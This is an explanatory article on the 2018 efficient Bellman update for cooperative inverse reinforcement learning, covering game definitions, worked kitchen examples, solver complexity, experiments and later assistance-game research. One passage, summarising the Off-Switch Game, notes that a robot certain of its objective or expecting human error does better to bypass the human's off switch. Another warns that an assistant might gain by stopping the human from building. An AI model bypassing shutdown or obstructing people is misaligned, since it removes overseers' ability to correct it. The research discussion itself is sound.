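# The efficient Bellman update for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Malik and colleagues, 2018)

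## What problem was the paper meant to solve?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a robot (meaning any AI system) who share a task when only the person knows its goal. Both get the same score, so the robot has a reason to work out the goal and the person has a reason to help. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed the model in 2016 as a precise version of the value alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their users really want. Finding the best behaviour for the two players takes a lot of computation, even when the task is tiny. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) greatly reduced the computation needed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

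In the paper's running example, a human and a robot cook with bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (2 bread, 1 meat) or tomato soup (1 bread, 1 meat, 2 tomatoes). On every turn, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they end up with the meal she wants and 0 otherwise. The robot does not know which meal that is, and she cannot tell it. Although this last rule looks artificial with only two recipes to choose from, Malik and colleagues include it to represent the difficulty people have in specifying what they want in more complicated situations.

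### Why the robot has to learn the reward

Normally a designer writes down a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. This fails when the formula is wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which defined CIRL, repeats an example from a textbook. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, forever, and a better optimiser would only do this faster. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote that textbook, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly once a system leaves the laboratory. He described the alternative in an interview with Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher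 Stuart Russell*: "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want".

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older technique, uses a person's actions to infer the reward function that would make those actions sensible. It assumes that the robot only observes, and that the human acts as an expert on her own, as if nobody were learning from her. Both assumptions fail in the kitchen, where the robot has to cook from the first turn while it learns from her.

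The second assumption is more harmful than it seems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because a good teacher would stop to show where the spare beans are. In the kitchen example, both recipes need bread, so a human who starts with bread makes useful progress but tells the robot almost nothing about which recipe they want. Starting with tomatoes would have shown the robot which one, but a human who ignores the robot has no reason to prefer them.

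CIRL drops both assumptions by making the human and the robot players in one game.

### The game

Formally, a CIRL game consists of the following, with the kitchen's version of each:

- S, the states of the world: how much of each ingredient they have prepared.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot: prepare one unit of something, or nothing.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions. The kitchen has no chance in it; the quantities just go up.
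- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ is a recipe.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀(s, θ), the distribution that supplies the starting state and the recipe. Both players know this distribution.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

At the start, only the human sees θ. From then on, both the human and the robot see the state, both act, and each sees what the other did. A policy for the human maps θ and the history so far to an action, while a policy for the robot maps only the history to an action. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

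Teaching and learning are not part of this definition, but they appear in solutions because they increase the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example. A human makes two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, then acting alone she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. So she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A robot that assumed she was choosing as if alone would wrongly infer that she values the two items equally, since only then would an expert in isolation make one of each. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever her value for paperclips lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

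### Planning when the recipe is hidden

Such games would be easier to solve if the human chose her actions based only on her recipe and what is already prepared, without considering the robot. She would then be part of the robot's environment, and the robot would face a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts in a world whose state it cannot fully see. Here the robot cannot see the recipe, but it can observe the human's actions.

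The robot cannot see the state, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. Suppose it starts at 50% sandwich and 50% soup, and the human chooses at random among the ingredients her recipe needs. She picks bread first half the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup. If the robot sees her pick bread, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief to 60% sandwich and 40% soup. If it sees her pick tomatoes, it updates to 100% soup.

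A *conditional plan* specifies the robot's first action and a further plan for each thing it might then observe. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot starts by preparing meat. If the human responds with bread, the robot prepares a second slice; if she responds with tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes; and if she responds with meat, it does nothing.

An *alpha-vector* lists the value of one conditional plan in every state. Suppose the robot has added meat, the human has added bread, and one turn remains. The human will add what her recipe still lacks: bread for the sandwich or tomatoes for the soup. If the robot does nothing, the sandwich is right but the soup is one tomato short, so this plan is worth 1 in the sandwich state and 0 in the soup state. If the robot adds tomatoes, the values are 0 and 1. The robot believes the human wants the sandwich with probability 0.6 and the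 soup with probability 0.4, so doing nothing has an expected value of 0.6 and adding tomatoes 0.4. It therefore does nothing, and lunch fails whenever the human wants soup. Better planning on the last turn could not prevent this, because the robot doesn't know which recipe she wants.

For longer plans an algorithm called value iteration starts at the last turn and works backwards. The step it repeats is the *Bellman update*, which computes what a plan is worth now from what its continuations are worth:

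α_σ(x) = R(x) + γ · Σ P(x′, z | x, a) · α_v(z)(x′)

Here σ is the plan, a is its first action, and v(z) is the plan to follow after observation z. The sum runs over all next states x′ and all observations z. P is the probability of reaching x′ and observing z. For the simple human above, P is fixed before planning begins.

In a CIRL game, the human cares what the robot will conclude from her action, so she chooses it based on how the robot plans to respond. P therefore changes with the robot's plan, and the plan in turn depends on P. The problem is no longer a POMDP, which requires a fixed P.

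### One planner for two players

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but observe different things. Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than ordinary POMDPs. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time.

The solution came from control theory, and the 2016 paper credits it to Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the controllers see in common. Because the right action may depend on something only one controller knows, the coordinator gives each controller a *prescription*, a table with one action for each thing that controller might privately know. Their smallest example has two controllers, each of which sees one shared bit and one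 private bit and must output a bit. Brute force means comparing 256 pairs of strategies. A coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately, with 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so it compares only 32 pairs in all and still finds the best strategies.

This trick suits a CIRL game unusually well because the robot has no private information and the human's only private information is θ. The coordinator therefore prescribes a single action for the robot and a *decision rule* for the human, which is a table with one action for each possible θ. In a single move, the coordinator might have the robot prepare bread, and have the human prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The rule determines both what the human does and what the robot can infer from it. Here, the robot can infer from tomatoes that she wants soup. If the rule were to prepare bread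 in either case, her action would reveal nothing about what she wants.

The coordinator does not know θ, so its problem is a one-agent POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a reward parameter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP with the same total reward. They also prove that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so neither player needs to remember the rest of the history. These results made CIRL games easier to solve than the general case, and any POMDP algorithm could, in principle, solve one.

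The drawback is the number of actions. A decision rule assigns a human action to each reward parameter, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules. The coordinator can pair each rule with any robot action, which gives it |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| actions in total. In a kitchen with only two ingredients, each player has three actions (one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing), and the totals are as follows.

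| Possible recipes | Decision rules for the human | Actions for the coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 243 |
| 5 | 243 | 729 |
| 6 | 729 | 2,187 |

Each new recipe multiplies the count by the number of human actions. Adding ingredients increases the count more slowly. With two recipes, the kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes gives 64 actions, and one with seven ingredients gives 512.

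The number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of actions. A two-turn plan needs a first action and a follow-up for each of the three things the human might do, so a robot with 3 actions has 3⁴ = 81 such plans. A coordinator with 27 actions has 27⁴ = 531,441, and adding a third recipe raises this to 81⁴, or about 43 million. Algorithms discard most of these plans along the way, but only after generating them. The 2016 paper had warned that the reduced problem "still has a much larger action space" and might remain very hard.

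It also acknowledged a second weakness. The coordinator programs both players, but nobody can program the human. The resulting robot policy is optimal only if the human always picks the best action, which people don't do. Malik and colleagues addressed both problems together by computing the human's response inside each planning step, so that no one has to list her decision rules.

### What Berkeley wanted from these games

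The 2018 paper belongs to a research programme with much larger ambitions. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch a Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Russell. The investigators included Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 and 2018 papers. CHAI describes its goal as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". It is concerned about control, because people cannot predict the solutions that very capable machines will find, and some of those solutions may do irreversible harm.

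Russell proposed leaving the machine uncertain about its objective. This uncertainty matters only if the robot can still learn about the reward from human behaviour, which gives it a reason to wait for that evidence. A robot that can never learn more may as well average over the possible rewards and act on the average, as the kitchen robot did on its last turn.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) worked this out for the case that matters most to the programme. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, which gives the human the chance to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human switches the robot off exactly when the action is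 bad. The paper proves that a robot facing a rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. A robot certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects the human to make mistakes, it does better to bypass her.

The same paper describes limits to this result. If the human is prone to error, the robot may have no reason to defer, as with a toddler in a self-driving car. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is also less useful. The game lasts for only one decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information. The paper lists sequential settings as a next step.

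The programme's boldest claims concern sequential settings. In a workshop talk, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) said that in optimal CIRL solutions the robot has an incentive to ask questions first, the human has an incentive to teach, and her behaviour looks "suboptimal" to an observer who expects an expert. Checking these claims in a game of several turns requires computing optimal play. A guarantee about optimal robots is also of little practical use if no one can work out what an optimal robot would do. At that point the claims had little support: the paperclip example, in which each player moves once, and a simulated navigation task. In the navigation task, the human's policy was an approximate best response to a robot running standard IRL, so neither player's policy came from an optimal pair.

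*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) took the first step with a human who makes mistakes, solved kitchen games with up to four recipes, and named efficient solution methods as a priority for later work. Fisac, Malik and Palaniappan, three of the six people who wrote the 2018 paper, had also worked on the 2017 paper, but not on the 2016 paper that defined the problem. The 2018 paper describes the game with bread, meat and tomatoes as intractable until then, which slightly overstates the case given the kitchen games solved in 2017. It also criticises the 2017 algorithm because it did not guarantee an optimal solution and did not scale.

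## How does the modified update work, and when is its answer optimal?

Value iteration works backwards, so by the time it reaches a turn, it has already built and valued the robot's possible plans for later turns. Each candidate plan therefore specifies what the robot will do after the human chooses bread, tomatoes or any other action. The human also knows her own recipe, so she faces no uncertainty and her best action is easy to compute.

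### From decision rules to a single maximum

Let x stand for a world state together with a recipe θ, which never changes. A robot plan σ starts with the action a_R and continues with the plan v(a_H) after the human's action a_H. In the 2016 reduction, the coordinator also chooses her decision rule δ, so the standard update computes a separate alpha-vector for every combination of δ and σ:

α_δ,σ(x) = R(x) + γ · Σ T(x′ | x, δ(θ), a_R) · α_v(δ(θ))(x′)

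The sum runs over next states x′. The modified update starts from the human's Q-value for each action, which is the reward she can expect from the next turn onwards:

Q_H(x, a_H, σ) = Σ T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) · α_v(a_H)(x′)

The planner already has everything on the right-hand side. T belongs to the game, a_R and v belong to the plan, and the previous step of value iteration produced the alpha-vectors. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value, which gives Eq. 3 in the paper by Malik and colleagues:

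α_σ(x) = R(x) + γ · max over a_H of Q_H(x, a_H, σ)

The modified update no longer includes the decision rule δ. The human's behaviour still depends on the robot's plan, but the planner can compute that behaviour as it evaluates each plan.

The same shortcut would not work for the robot because, unlike the human, it doesn't know which entry of an alpha-vector applies. The planner therefore has to keep many robot plans and compare them at each belief.

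### One backup by hand

In this example, the kitchen has bread, meat and tomatoes, the counter starts empty, and there are two turns with no discounting. In one plan, the robot first prepares meat and then replies to the human's first action as shown in the table. The last two columns give the value of each outcome, assuming the human plays the last turn as well as she can.

| Her first action | Robot's reply | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
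| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the counter holds one meat and one bread after the first turn, and the robot then does nothing. A human who wants a sandwich completes it by adding a second slice of bread, but one who wants soup needs two more units of tomato and can add only one. In the second row, a sandwich is no longer possible because the counter already holds tomato. The soup still needs bread and a second unit of tomato, and the human and the robot each add one of these.

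These columns contain the human's Q-values. Eq. 3 takes the highest number in each column, so the plan's alpha-vector is (1, 1), and the team makes the right meal whichever one she wants. Here she chooses bread only if she wants a sandwich, whereas when she chose her ingredients as if alone, the robot could still be unsure on the last turn what she wanted after she chose bread.

For this robot plan, the standard update would go through all 16 decision rules. Two give the vector (1, 1) by choosing tomatoes for soup and either bread or nothing for a sandwich. Six give (1, 0), two give (0, 1) and six give (0, 0). The modified update uses eight numbers and produces only (1, 1), the one vector worth keeping.

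Theorem 1 says that, for any CIRL game, value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy. The proof rests on the fact that the inner maximum never prunes the human's best action. In terms of the table, any decision rule picks one number from each column, and none can beat the column's maximum. The vector from Eq. 3 is therefore at least as good as every rival for each recipe, and so at every belief b:

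max over δ of Σ b(θ) · Q_H(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) · max over a_H of Q_H(θ, a_H)

The right-hand side is also achievable, because picking the best action for each recipe is a decision rule. The guarantee applies to the pair of policies and assumes that the human knows the robot's plan and responds to it perfectly.

### What becomes cheaper and what stays exponential

One step of value iteration takes time and memory proportional to the number of actions. The modified update replaces the coordinator's actions with the robot's |A_R| actions, which reduces the time and memory per step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ| (Theorem 2).

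The saving compounds over several turns because each step starts with fewer plans from the step before. If the human and the robot have three actions each and there are two recipes, the modified update reduces the number of plans before pruning by a factor of 9 for one turn and 6,561 for two.

The modified update still has the ordinary difficulty of POMDPs, which is that the number of plans can grow very quickly with each turn. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) gives the worst-case number of plans after one exact step as |A| × N^|O|, for |A| actions, N continuations and |O| observations. In a CIRL game the robot's observations are the human's actions, so the number is |A_R| × N^|A_H|, where |A_R| and |A_H| are the numbers of robot and human actions. With three actions each and no pruning, there are 3 plans for one turn, 81 for two and 1,594,323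 for three. With four actions each, there are 4, 1,024 and about 4.4 trillion.

The number of recipes no longer appears in this count, although more recipes make each alpha-vector longer. Adding an ingredient increases the computation more than adding a recipe does, because it gives both players another action.

To reduce the number of plans, the planner can prune any plan for which, at every belief, some other plan does at least as well, but checking a plan may require solving a linear program. Pineau and colleagues report that even with good pruning, the number of plans often grows exponentially with the number of turns.

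A single-round game shows how the modified update removes the factor that is exponential in the number of possible preferences. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human act first and the assistant reply. With three actions each and six possible preferences, the human has 3⁶ = 729 policies and the assistant has 3³ = 27, which makes 19,683 pairs. As in the modified update, they fix the assistant's replies and give the human her best response, which leaves 27 candidates. That number is still exponential in the number of human actions, and they prove that the remaining search is hard even to approximate closely. For games with more turns, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe planning over beliefs as intractable at run time, despite an exponential improvement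 over the plain POMDP reduction.

### A human who makes mistakes

Eq. 3 assumes that the human always takes her best action. Eq. 4 replaces the maximum with an average over what she might do:

α_σ(x) = R(x) + γ · Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(x, a_H, σ)

The sum runs over the human's actions, and π_H is the probability that she takes each one. Malik and colleagues require only that π_H depend on her Q-values, which already take the robot's responses into account. Their main example is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_H) and makes fewer mistakes when β is higher. The update requires no more computation than Eq. 3.

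Suppose that β = 5 in the kitchen example and that she makes mistakes only on the first turn. The plan in the table is then worth 0.993 if she wants a sandwich and 0.980 if she wants soup. The value is higher for the sandwich because two of her four first actions lead to it.

Exact value iteration with Eq. 4 is not guaranteed to find the robot's optimal policy for an imperfect human, although Malik and colleagues present the equation as a way to do so. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the maximum, and the paper has no matching theorem for Eq. 4. A small example shows that the resulting policy can be suboptimal. The calculation is this reference's own, not a published criticism.

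Suppose there is only one recipe, so the robot has nothing to learn, and the human has two actions. The better action is worth 1. The worse action is worth 0.5 if the robot gives a good reply and 0 if it gives a bad one. Again let β = 5.

- If the robot always replies well, she takes the better action with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2.5) ≈ 0.924. The team expects 0.924 × 1 + 0.076 × 0.5 ≈ 0.962.
- If the robot commits to the bad reply, her two actions are further apart in value and she makes fewer mistakes. She takes the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e^−5) ≈ 0.993, and the team expects about 0.993.

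Value iteration with pruning never finds the second plan. It starts with the last turn, where the bad reply is worse than the good one at every belief, so it discards the bad reply before taking the human's choice into account. This does no harm if the human is perfectly rational, because improving one of her options can never lower the maximum. But if she chooses according to a Boltzmann distribution, improving an option makes her choose it more often, which can lower the average value. This happens whenever the option is worth less than the average by more than 1/β. Here the option is worth about 0.46 less than the average, and 1/β is 0.2.

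Without pruning, the planner would evaluate both plans and choose the better one, but it would have to keep the 1.6 million plans counted above.

A designer might reasonably prefer the robot worth 0.962 to the better plan. The better plan works only if the human knows that the robot will answer her mistakes with a bad reply, and the robot has to follow through even when a good reply is available. With several recipes, pruning does not consistently rule out such commitments, because a reply that is bad for one recipe survives if it is good for another. The loss in this example also shrinks quickly as the human improves, and is below 0.0001 at β = 20.

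Boltzmann averages cause another problem in tasks with no last turn, which Asadi and Littman explain in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The maximum is a *non-expansion*, meaning that if corresponding entries in two lists of values differ by at most some amount, so do the lists' maxima. This ensures that value iteration settles on one answer. The Boltzmann average lacks this property, and Asadi and Littman give a simple decision problem in which value iteration using it has two stable answers. A game with a fixed number of turns, like the kitchen, avoids this problem because the calculation starts from known values at the end.

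### Planning at a sample of beliefs

Larger games need approximate algorithms, and Malik and colleagues adapt two. One is point-based value iteration (PBVI), which limits the number of plans by choosing a sample of beliefs and keeping only the best alpha-vector at each. The adapted version calculates the human's Q-values inside each backup and uses them to predict her action. To add new beliefs, it simulates one step from each stored belief and keeps the resulting beliefs that are far from those already stored.

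Theorem 3 bounds the error of the adapted algorithm by

(R_max − R_min) · ε_B / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε_B is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one. The error therefore goes to zero as the stored beliefs fill the space. As a guarantee for a particular run, the bound is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, it equals 400 × ε_B. In the kitchen, where the total reward is at most 1, it is informative only if every reachable belief lies within 0.0025 of a stored one.

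Pineau and colleagues proved the same bound for ordinary PBVI, assuming that the vector kept at each stored belief is the best one there. Ordinary PBVI finds that vector with little computation by choosing the best continuation for each observation separately. In a CIRL game, these choices affect one another. Under the plan in the table, bread signals that the human wants a sandwich. Another plan could reply to bread with tomatoes and to waiting with bread. A human who wants soup would then start with bread, one who wants a sandwich would wait, and both would get their meal. So the best reply to bread depends on the reply to waiting.

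The backup rule in the 2018 paper still chooses a continuation for each human action separately. The argument in the proof of Theorem 3 is that each step is a valid backup for some POMDP, but the proof does not discuss this dependence. With a Boltzmann-rational human, the bound also fails if error is measured against the best achievable plan. In the example with one recipe, a few stored beliefs cover every reachable belief exactly, so the bound is zero, but PBVI would still discard the bad reply and achieve only 0.962.

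### Planning by simulation

The second algorithm, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), builds a search tree of possible histories by simulating the game many times, instead of computing alpha-vectors. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the current belief. At each point, it adds each action's average return so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely tried actions, and picks the action with the highest total. Silver and Veness introduced POMCP in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* to handle huge numbers of states, and applied it to a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. But each action adds a branch at every point in the tree, so POMCP is a poor fit for the coordinator, whose actions are decision rules and therefore very numerous.

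In the adapted version, the tree branches only on the robot's and the human's actions. For each human action at each point in the tree, the algorithm keeps a separate running average of the return for each θ. Each simulation draws a recipe θ, such as soup, and the simulated human chooses an action using the averages for soup, with a similar bonus for rarely tried actions. The algorithm then uses the return to update the soup average for the action she took. If four earlier returns averaged 0.5 and the fifth is 1, the new average is 0.6. These averages estimate her Q-values, which exact value iteration would get from the alpha-vectors.

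According to Theorem 4, with suitable exploration the estimated values converge to the optimal ones, and the bias after N visits is of order log(N)/N. In the proof, the simulations try every human action infinitely often, so the averages approach the human's true Q-values. At that point the game is an ordinary POMDP, and the convergence theorem of Silver and Veness applies.

The proof's weak point is its reliance on "true Q-values", which depend on the robot's later replies. The algorithm is still learning those replies from the simulated human's choices. Two learners who adapt to each other can settle on a signalling code that works but is not the best available, since neither gains by changing it alone. In the kitchen example, settling on either of the two codes above would lose nothing, as both have a value of 1. In a game where one code has a higher value than another, the proof does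 not rule out convergence to the worse one.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mutual adjustment by planning against a fixed model of the human, which makes the game an ordinary POMDP from the start. Its tree search predicts the human's actions with a neural network, while the adapted POMCP uses running averages.

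## How large a game could it solve, and how far has solving come since?

Malik and colleagues compared the modified update with the standard one on kitchen games of increasing size. The robot started every game believing that all recipes were equally likely. The first experiment, with two ingredients, used exact value iteration and measured how long each version took to find the best robot policy.

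| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.448 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 394.546 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 s |

The modified update was about 63 times faster with two recipes and about 3,550 times faster with three. Theorem 2 gives factors of 9 and 27 for a single step of value iteration, but the saving compounds with each further step. For two-turn plans before pruning, the factors are 6,561 and 531,441. The measured speed-ups lie between the one-turn and two-turn factors, probably because pruning discards many plans.

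The failure at four recipes is also consistent with the growth in the number of two-turn plans. Adding a third recipe multiplied that number by 81 and made the standard update 89 times slower, which is a similar increase. A fourth recipe raises the number to about 3.5 billion, and the computer had 16 GB of memory, or less than 5 bytes for each plan.

Adding ingredients increased solving time more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update had not solved the game after two hours, while the modified update took five seconds, 16 times as long as it needed for six recipes and two ingredients. Malik and colleagues also wanted to vary the number of turns in a small study with people, but they could solve the longer games only with POMCP, the approximate tree search. POMCP's policies might not have been optimal, or equally good from one run to the next, so the researchers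 kept every game in the study to two turns.

### Larger kitchens and a Mars rover

Malik and colleagues measured how good a policy each approximate solver found within a fixed budget. PBVI, which plans at a sample of beliefs, had one hour. With three or four ingredients, the standard and adapted versions of PBVI both reached the maximum value of 0.9025, which is below 1 because of discounting. The standard version scored 0 with five ingredients, but the adapted version still reached the maximum with five, six and seven.

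Both versions had difficulty with more recipes. With four recipes, the adapted version scored 0.679, about three quarters of the maximum, and the standard one scored 0.451, exactly half. A robot would earn three quarters of the maximum by making the right meal for three of the four recipes, and half by making it for two.

Each solver in the POMCP experiment ran 30,000 simulations. One solver was FV-POMCP, a tree search for teams whose members can all see one another's actions. With two recipes, ordinary POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, and FV-POMCP's results varied widely. Only the adapted version of POMCP solved the games with six and seven ingredients. It probably did better than ordinary POMCP because it had fewer actions to try. With seven ingredients, the coordinator has 512 possible first actions, so 30,000 simulations allow about 59 tries of each. The robot alone has eight,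 which allows 3,750 tries of each.

The results with four recipes and four ingredients are less decisive. Adapted POMCP averaged 0.631, FV-POMCP 0.511 and ordinary POMCP 0.429, but the reported spreads (±0.221, ±0.124 and ±0.183) overlap. The solvers were limited by number of simulations, not by time, so these scores do not show which is fastest.

In a second test, a human and a rover collected rocks on a 5 × 5 patch of Mars. The rover drives itself for part of the day and the human steers it for the rest, but only the human knows how valuable each type of rock is. Each action in this game is a whole route. Once the rover could take more than one step at a time, POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately. The adapted version solved the game within two hours when the human and the rover could take two steps each.

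Malik and colleagues stress that one of their games had about 10¹⁰ states, which shows that the solver could handle a large world. But most of that size comes from the quantities of ingredients on the counter, which both players can see, and play may reach very few of those states. In a two-turn kitchen with seven ingredients, for example, only 330 combinations of ingredients can occur. The robot has to work out only the human's goal, and according to Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistance games that researchers had studied before 2025, including those of Malik and colleagues, had around ten possible goals or fewer.

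### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell and Dragan, raised that number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in a game based on the block-building video game Minecraft. An assistant helps a human build a house from a plan that only the human can see. They work in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types, including air. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

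No computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict how likely each block type is at each location in the finished house. This takes only 11,000 numbers. It works because the score is a sum over blocks, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the prediction for that location. If the reward depended on how the blocks fit together, these separate predictions would not be enough.

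Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. The resulting assistant was no help. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. With extra training signals, it built 7% of the house. One of these signals rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

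AssistanceZero separates predicting the human from choosing the assistant's actions. It extends AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with tree search to learn chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero's search requires the result of each move. In an assistance game, that result depends on the human's next action and her hidden goal, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both. The search tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the network's predictions, estimates the reward from the predicted house, and repeats from the new state. Training then shifts the network's choices towards the actions the search favoured, and corrects its predictions using the simulated human's actual actions and goal.

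A simulated human working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the human took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%, with the assistant contributing 27 percentage points. The trained network did equally well without search, so search was useful mainly for training. In a smaller test, a version without the layers that carry information from one step to the next contributed nothing to the house, presumably because it could not accumulate evidence about the goal.

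### Which human to plan for

AssistanceZero needs a model of the human before it can plan, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained to maximise the reward, and one of these was roughly Boltzmann-rational, like the human in Eq. 4. Three were trained to imitate recordings of five people building houses, and three combined imitation with search.

The two reward maximisers were by far the worst at predicting what people did. They also built too fast, finishing at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The imitators built too slowly, and the best of them finished 41%. The best combined model finished 75%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the rest of their experiments. These results are a reason for caution in applying the 2018 method, which needs a formula to turn the human's Q-values into action probabilities. The usual formula described people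 badly in this task.

They then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a model fine-tuned to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned model 1.7 and the human player 4.0. The sample is small, but the gap between AssistanceZero and the fine-tuned model is well outside the margins of error (±0.4 and ±0.3). Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

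AssistanceZero achieves this scale by solving an easier problem than the modified Bellman update does. It plans against a fixed model of the human, so the human's and robot's policies together may be worse than the best possible pair. In the kitchen example, if the simulated human never used tomatoes to signal that she wanted soup, a robot trained with her would have no reason to learn a plan that relies on that signal.

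### A limit on every solver

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, also at Berkeley, returned to the joint problem in their simpler game, in which the human acts once and the assistant replies once. The players repeat this exchange over many rounds, and the human's preference may change between rounds. As in the modified update, the human gives her best response to the assistant's policy. If S is the set of action–reply pairs that the assistant's policy allows, its value for a preference θ is

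V_θ(S) = max over (a_H, a_A) in S of r(a_H, a_A; θ)

This value has diminishing returns. Adding a pair to a large set helps less than adding it to a small one, because the human may already have an option that is just as good. Fast algorithms can approximately maximise functions of this kind, guaranteeing at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to design learning algorithms for both players. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. After T rounds, the shortfall per round is roughly proportional to T^(−1/4), or to T^(−1/2) if the players agree on a code beforehand. These guarantees do not apply directly to the kitchen, because they require the human to follow the prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round, which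 would give a kitchen robot evidence about the recipe. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer games in which the preference stays the same, as it does in the kitchen, for future work.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable.

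The proof starts from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. To turn this into an assistance game, suppose the robot can cook various dishes, each of which suits some of the tastes the human might have. The human has k buttons that only send a signal. The robot's policy assigns a dish to each button, and she presses one that brings her a dish she likes, if there is one. The best policy therefore assigns the k dishes that together suit the most tastes.

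Suppose there are two buttons and six equally likely tastes. Dish A suits tastes 1, 2 and 3, dish B suits 4, 5 and 6, and dish C suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. A robot that starts with the most popular dish, C, can satisfy at most five tastes, while A and B together satisfy all six. Good combinations become very hard to find when there are many dishes and buttons. In 1998, the computer scientist Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a combination that satisfies more than 63% as many tastes as the best one.

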